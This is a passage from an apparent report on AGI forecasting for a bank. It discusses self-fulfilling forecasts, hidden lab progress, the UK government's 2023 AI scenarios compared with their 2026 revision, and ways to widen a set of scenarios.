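An AGI forecast can affect what it predicts, unlike a weather forecast. A prediction that AGI is close may attract money and researchers, and so bring it closer. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies came to use it as a schedule, because each expected to fall behind if it didn't keep up.

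The comparison is limited because chip companies could coordinate their investment around a well-understood product, whereas AI companies can buy more computing power but can't be sure it will produce AGI. Sarma and colleagues don't measure how much any AGI forecast has changed the date of AGI.

For a bank, the more immediate danger may be that other banks act on the same scenario. Suppose every large bank reads the same AGI scenario and stops making long office loans. Landlords whose loans are due can't refinance, some have to sell, and office values fall. The banks then lose money as the scenario described, even though AGI hasn't arrived.

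A forecast can also prevent what it describes. If warnings that AGI would arrive in 2030 led governments to slow development, and AGI arrived in 2035, no score could show whether the forecasters had been wrong or had been heeded. Forecasts that assume no change in policy avoid part of this difficulty, but nobody can score them once the policy changes. A scenario meant to influence events, such as *AI 2040*, succeeds if it changes policy in this way, but the change makes its accuracy harder to establish.

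### Progress that outsiders can't see

If AI begins to do most AI research, much of the progress could happen inside laboratories before anyone releases a product. A company can publish a summary of that progress, but outsiders can't verify it without the internal productivity figures and code records that Sarma and colleagues consider the most informative evidence.

Honest reports from staff can also be wrong. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish their work when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools date from early 2025 and have improved a great deal since, so the result is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, but it does show that people who use AI all day can misjudge whether it is helping.

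Some researchers expect outsiders to have more warning than this suggests. They think AI will speed up research slightly, then moderately, then dramatically, and that companies will release products at each stage. More automation also needn't mean faster progress, because the remaining problems may be harder and companies may need the extra help just to maintain their pace.

Secrecy about unreleased AI models matters to a bank mainly because of the risk to its computer systems, since its tenants and borrowers are affected only once firms adopt the AI. If someone steals an unreleased model and uses it in an attack, the attack may be the bank's first sign that the model exists.

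### The UK's 2023 scenarios, three years later

The UK government's 2023 scenarios for 2030 offer a rare chance to compare an AI exercise with later events. The Government Office for Science gathered evidence for a companion paper between April and September 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. It revised the scenarios in June 2026 and explained many of its changes.

GO-Science kept the five axes but renamed most of them. It also added the axis for job losses and moved shortages of computing power and data from the access axis to the capability axis. The survival of the original five is only a modest success, because capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics are such broad headings that planners in 1890 could have used them to think about electricity.

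The scores are a more demanding test. GO-Science matched four of the old scenarios with successors, which gives 20 scores to compare.

| 2023 scenario and its successor | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints → Slow Burn | 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" → Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce → Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 |
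| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge → Take-Off | 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |

Ten of the 20 scores changed. The annex discusses six of the changes and doesn't mention the other four. Some changes corrected faulty logic and didn't depend on new events. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, for example, automation put many people out of work although AI use scored only 3. GO-Science raised that score to 5 because firms would have to adopt AI widely before it could displace so many workers.

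The capability scores understate how much had changed, because the same score now represents more capable AI. In the 2023 "Wild West" scenario, a 3 meant that AI in 2030 could produce convincing long videos, clone voices and write text that nobody could identify as AI-generated. In its successor, a 1 means that AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. The lowest level GO-Science now considers plausible for 2030 is therefore well above the level it called moderate three years earlier.

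The old scenarios also had autonomous AI arriving too late. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers unexpectedly produce highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s. By 2026, GO-Science was describing existing agents that could plan and carry out long tasks with little help. The length of the software tasks that leading models completed about half the time had risen from roughly 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The scenario's agents were more capable than that, but GO-Science, like Shell's team in 1972, had identified an important development and expected it later than it came.

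Its turning points for 2025 had mixed results. In the "Wild West" scenario, cheap AI products from authoritarian states began to sell around the world. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained for a fraction of what Western competitors spent, and China has since taken the lead in models that anyone can download. The scenarios came out three months after that release, but the text is dated January 2024 and describes GPT-4 as one of the newest models, so this looks like foresight. GO-Science was also right that competition would speed up the leading laboratories. It was wrong, in "AI Disrupts the Workforce", that shortages would push developers from general systems towards narrow ones.

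A few successes were almost inevitable, though. Four of the scenarios list 13 turning points between them. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7¹³ ≈ 99 per cent, and the expected number would be about four. GO-Science also allows the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, which makes the set very hard to prove wrong.

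Some of what happened was outside GO-Science's main scenarios but in one of its "wildcards", developments it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. In this wildcard, states compete economically, impose export controls, build their own chip supplies and neglect safety in favour of capability. By 2026, export controls had become an important policy tool, the US, the EU and China had invested heavily in domestic chipmaking, and the US government had shifted its emphasis from safety to growth. Some of this was already under way in 2023 (the US law subsidising chip factories dates from 2022), so GO-Science had less reason to call it unlikely.

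The revision created a new gap. In 2023, Knife's Edge combined the most capable AI with a safety score of 4. Its successor scores 1, so the 2026 set has no scenario in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and also does what its owners want. The bank's scenario, in which AGI arrives in 2030 and the bank's clients gradually adopt it, depends on roughly that combination.

### Whether several scenarios protect against surprise

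A range of scenarios can protect an organisation, as planners often argue, but only if it is wide enough that at least one scenario resembles what happens. The people who write the scenarios decide how wide it is. The 2023 set ran from AI that disappoints to possible AGI, yet within three years GO-Science had to raise the bottom of its capability scale.

Using many experts helps less than it seems if they have read the same papers and talk to one another. When n people estimate a number and their errors have a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of the 70 or so experts GO-Science consulted in 2023 would be as accurate as that of about nine independent experts, and with 0.5, about two. Nobody has measured these correlations, and scenarios aren't averages, but experts who share an assumption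 will still leave out the same futures.

Such an assumption can be built into the axes. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* presents five scenarios based on two variables. One is whether AI-automated research drives rapid progress towards general-purpose agents or progress levels off, leaving narrower systems. A future in which human researchers reach AGI at a steady pace fits neither description well. Readers of five different scenarios may not notice that this one is missing.

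The experts in the transport workshops were as confident at the end as at the beginning, which also counts against the idea that considering several scenarios makes people humbler. They did shift towards flexible strategies, which is more encouraging. A bank that makes five-year office loans instead of ten-year ones will have more choices in 2032, even if none of its scenarios included what happens.

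To widen the range, Sarma and colleagues recommend including people such as historians of technology and econometricians, and they value structured disagreement above consensus. A bank could also estimate how many events it has missed by having two teams work separately and compare their lists, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team names 20 events that could seriously damage the bank, the other names 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's events, so if the teams are independent, its 15 events are probably about half of all such events, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have named 25, leaving about five that neither thought of.

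If the teams think alike, the estimate will be too low. With 14 events in common, the same calculation gives a total of about 21, the number the two teams have already named, so the bank would conclude that it had missed almost nothing. It should therefore choose a second team that is likely to disagree with the first, and treat a near-perfect match between the lists as a reason to find a third team.
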